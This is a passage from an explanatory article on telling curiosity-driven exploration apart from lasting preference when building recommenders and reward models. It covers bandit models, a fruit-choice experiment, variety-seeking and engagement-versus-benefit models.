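| Points earned in the last round, as a share of the maximum | 91% | 95% |

In the longer game, 75 percent of participants tried nothing new in the last five rounds, although many had not yet found all the fruits they would have liked better than bread. By round 20, they underestimated the fruits they had never tried by about 15 points on average. A team that trained a recommender only on the last five rounds would learn from very stable choices, but would conclude that some people prefer bread to fruits that would earn them more.

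The game can't show whether people would stop exploring if it had no fixed end. Participants near the end had little time left to use what they learned, so it was reasonable to stop exploring. Some of the lost points also came from ordinary mistakes. In 21 percent of choices, participants bought an item they had already tried when they knew that another item on sale was better.

The design of the game kept the loss in the last round small, at 5 percent. Someone who bought only bread would still earn at least 81 percent of the maximum, because no fruit was worth more than 80 points. Delaney and colleagues expect larger losses with houses, jobs and partners, which people can't easily sample.

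### How one unlucky trial can end the search

People can also settle on the wrong option after trying everything. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) describes a standard example with two slot machines that pay either 1 or 0. Suppose the better machine pays 70 percent of the time and the worse one 50 percent. A player tries each machine once, then always plays the one with the higher average so far.

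There is a 15 percent chance (0.3 × 0.5) that the better machine pays nothing on its only trial and the worse one pays 1. The averages are then 0 and 1. As the player continues, the worse machine's average will drift down towards 0.5, but it can never reach 0 because it has already paid once, so the player never returns to the better machine. Economists call this *incomplete learning*, meaning that the person stops trying the best option after a limited number of attempts, however long they go on choosing.

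After 1,000 plays, this player's record has one play of the better machine and 999 of the worse one. If a team drops the first ten plays, it deletes the only evidence that the player tried the better machine. The remaining 990 plays look like a strong and consistent preference for the worse one.

More early trials reduce the risk but don't remove it. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models a long sequence of customers who can see how every earlier customer fared, as on a review site. It proves that customers can still abandon the better of two products after many early trials, even if they are mildly optimistic about products few people have tried. A small share of very optimistic customers helps a great deal, because they keep testing the product everyone else has given up on.

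In their 2026 paper, Banihashem and colleagues consider whether it helps if each person makes several choices in a row and so has a reason to explore for their own benefit. One example is people who try a task several times with an AI system and share their experiences. In the main model, any fixed number of choices per person leaves some risk of settling on the worse option. The researchers conclude that someone else has to encourage exploration, even when people already do some of it themselves.

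These proofs assume that people are alike and that trying one option teaches them nothing about the other. In some models where people's circumstances vary enough, people collectively try every option simply because different options look best to different people.

### Keeping the choices and modeling the exploration

A team that keeps exploratory choices can learn from them. Giles and Chan showed that a learner's trials can reveal preferences that an expert's settled behavior hides. Early choices also show which options a person has tried, which helps the team interpret later ones.

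Suppose 100 listeners start by playing jazz. Fifty of them try folk, after which 20 switch to folk and 30 go back to jazz. A year later, 80 of the 100 listeners are playing jazz. A team that deleted the early plays would conclude that 80 percent prefer jazz, and would miss that only 60 percent of the people who tried both chose jazz. If the other 50 have the same tastes, 60 percent is the right figure for everyone. But they may have avoided folk because they correctly expected to dislike it, so the true figure is probably between 60 and 80 percent.

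To correct the scores themselves, the team needs an accurate model of how people explore. Suppose annotators have a lasting preference of 0.3 for an unusual answer and curiosity adds 0.2, so the fitted difference is 0.5. A team that assumes a curiosity bonus of 0.8 will subtract it, get −0.3, and wrongly conclude that annotators prefer the other answer.

The next table uses the same training settings as the earlier chatbot example.

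| What the team does | Score difference | How often the chatbot gives the unusual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true preference | +0.3 | 77% |
| Leaves the curiosity in | +0.5 | 88% |
| Subtracts too large a bonus | −0.3 | 23% |

In this case, the correction distorts the score far more than curiosity did. Subtracting a bonus brings the score closer to the truth only if the assumed bonus is less than twice the real one. A team that hasn't estimated the bonus from its own data, for example with the randomized test, should therefore subtract little or nothing.

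People in the fruit game also didn't explore the way a textbook model predicts. Those with 20 rounds ahead had more to gain from early trials than those with 10, but they tried fewer of the available goods in the first round. In the last round, when information had no further use, about a third of participants still didn't buy what their own information suggested was best. Delaney and colleagues suggest that some of these people liked or disliked risk, and that others made mistakes. A model that treats every such choice as exploration would misclassify these last-round choices.

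The team can avoid guessing the size of the bonus by using early choices only to record what each person has tried. It can then give more weight to choices between options the person already knows. This doesn't show whether people who never tried an option would like it, but the team can identify them and avoid treating their choices as informed.

### Is curiosity itself a preference?

The aim so far has been to recover informed preferences, which by definition leave out curiosity, because nobody can be curious about something they already know completely. Someone who already knew every detail of a mystery novel might see little point in reading it, so a system that served only their informed preferences might never recommend a mystery.

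Preference could be defined more broadly as what people would choose if they knew what the whole experience was like, including finding out. A reader who knows how much they enjoy not knowing the ending can make an informed choice to read a mystery. This definition fits Harsanyi's view that curiosity is a desire in its own right, and the evidence that some people will pay a little for information they can't use.

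Even if curiosity counts as a preference, it is a preference for finding something out, not for the thing itself. Suppose someone values an unusual answer 0.5 less than a conventional one, but curiosity adds 0.8 to the first unusual answer they see and nothing to later ones. Relative to conventional answers, the first unusual one is worth +0.3 and each later one −0.5, so ten are worth −4.2 in total. A reward model that learned only from first encounters would give each answer +0.3 and predict a total of +3. To satisfy this person's curiosity, a system would need to keep track of what they have already seen.

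What the system should do also depends on why the person is choosing something different.

| What the person wants | How a system could provide it | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| To choose better later | Offer cheap trials of unfamiliar options while the person still has many choices ahead | When the person knows what the option is like |
| To know for its own sake | Provide previews, explanations and surprises, without assuming that the person wants more of the same | When they lose interest in finding out more |
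| Variety | Rotate among things the person already likes | When the gaps between repeats are long enough to prevent boredom |

Suppose someone asks a music service for folk. If they are choosing music for a long trip, a few short samples now will help them. If they only wonder what a nyckelharpa sounds like, one recording may be enough. If they are tired of jazz but already love folk, the service can play their favorites without looking for anything new.

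### Do people want the variety they choose?

It is hard to decide how much variety a system should offer, because people don't always enjoy variety at the time. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999), in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, found that people switch to things they like less, even though they would have enjoyed repeating a favorite more. Looking back, however, people rated varied sequences more highly, including ones with less-liked items. A system that maximized enjoyment from moment to moment would therefore repeat favorites more often than one that maximized how fondly people remember the experience.

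The size of this conflict is uncertain. Brown and Feinberg (2004) reanalyzed the data in *A Variety of Effects* and found that variety affected enjoyment more strongly than the first analysis suggested. They still found that memory favors varied sequences, but suggest this may come from what people actually experienced.

Other people can also influence how much a person varies their choices. In *Sequential Variety-Seeking in Group Settings*, Ariely reports that people eating together ordered more varied dishes than chance would produce. In a study with beer, the effect disappeared when people had to choose as individuals. A study with wine found that people in groups were partly trying to gather information and partly trying to appear unique. If a delivery app records an unusual order from a group dinner, either motive could easily be mistaken for the account holder's taste.

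### When satisfying curiosity makes people worse off

A person may also be curious about things they would rather not spend time on. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a person on a video or social media site as having an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the person automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the forward-looking side decides whether to stay. The researchers treat the forward-looking side's preferences as the person's real ones.

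In the model, v is the average value of an item while the person still wants more, and W is what they could get from spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, they still want more with probability q. The chance that an item hooks the impulsive side is p. Then, for someone who visits the site,

average number of items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

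The second term in each line covers the time the person keeps going after having had enough. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Both changes double the length of a visit, but one doubles the benefit and the other reduces it to zero. If the site made the content in the last row any harder to stop watching, the person would be better off not visiting. Someone who saw only the length of visits couldn't tell the two changes apart.

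Curiosity could have either effect, although the model isn't specifically about curiosity. A documentary might keep people watching because each part raises a question they care about, while a series of clips that withhold the ending might keep them watching even though they regret it afterwards. A system that treats all viewing time as satisfied curiosity would reward both.

Return visits are better evidence than long visits in this model, because the forward-looking side decides whether to visit. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, measured enjoyment and return visits in live tests on a platform with billions of users. One version of the recommender spread its suggestions more evenly. Another earned four times the usual reward when a user responded well to a suggestion from a topic they hadn't engaged with in the past week.

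In offline tests, the two methods could produce about the same variety of topics. But in live tests, only the method that rewarded successful discoveries significantly improved the platform's measure of enjoyment. Its users also came back on more days. Over six weeks, they engaged with more topics than other users, and the gap grew. This method had been less accurate offline at predicting what users would consume, so a team that chose a recommender by accuracy alone would have rejected it.

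These results suggest that people benefit from finding new things they like, not just from seeing more varied content. But an interest that is new to the recommender may not be new to the user. Someone who has fished for 20 years may never have watched a fishing video on the platform. Part of the improvement may have come from the recommender detecting existing interests, which has nothing to do with curiosity.

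### Which mistake is worse?

A system can mistake curiosity for lasting taste, or discourage exploration so much that people's early tastes become fixed. AI assistants that remember their users risk both. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) found that assistants tend to overuse stored preferences, which can make their answers less varied. When a user wanted a gift for a cat, a model drew on irrelevant stored preferences and leaned towards party ideas. *AlpsBench* (2026), a test based on real conversations, found that current models have difficulty when preferences change. An assistant with these weaknesses might keep bringing up a subject someone asked about once, and keep suggesting restaurants they liked five years ago.

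For a rough comparison of the losses, suppose an app chooses where the diner in the restaurant example eats. The diner still expects the new restaurant to be 0.3 worse than the old one, and has 100 dinners left after the first visit. The table shows how much enjoyment the diner loses, on average, compared with trying the new restaurant once and then always going to the better one.

| What the app does | Average loss |
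|---|---|
| Treats the trial as a lasting taste for 10 dinners, then corrects itself | 5.7 |
| Never lets the diner try the new place | 26.4 |
| Treats the trial as a lasting taste for all 100 dinners | 56.7 |

If the app corrects itself quickly, mistaking curiosity for taste harms the diner much less than preventing the trial does. The mistake does more harm only if it lasts for more than about 46 dinners. Preventing the trial would do less harm if the diner had fewer dinners left, and with none left it would leave the diner 0.3 better off.

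When a system infers a taste wrongly, the mistake is usually easier to notice than a prevented trial, because people can skip the songs or complain about the restaurant. When a system prevents a trial, users don't know what they missed and the log contains no sign of it. Ordinary live tests can also favor too little exploration. According to Bi, Chi and colleagues (2023), such tests often show that a recommender's exploration has no effect on engagement or even reduces it, because they miss the long-term benefits. The researchers instead measured how exploration enlarges the range of content a platform can recommend, and connected that growth to users' long-term experience.

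A recommender that updates every day can keep exploratory choices, as long as it stops acting on them when people lose interest. Keeping them is riskier for reward models, because developers may use the same scores for months and the people who explored are often not the people who use the resulting chatbot. But if the developer filters out every choice of an unusual format, users who would have come to like that format may never see it. When it is unclear whether people chose a format out of curiosity or preference, the chatbot could give the conventional answer and offer the unusual one as an option.
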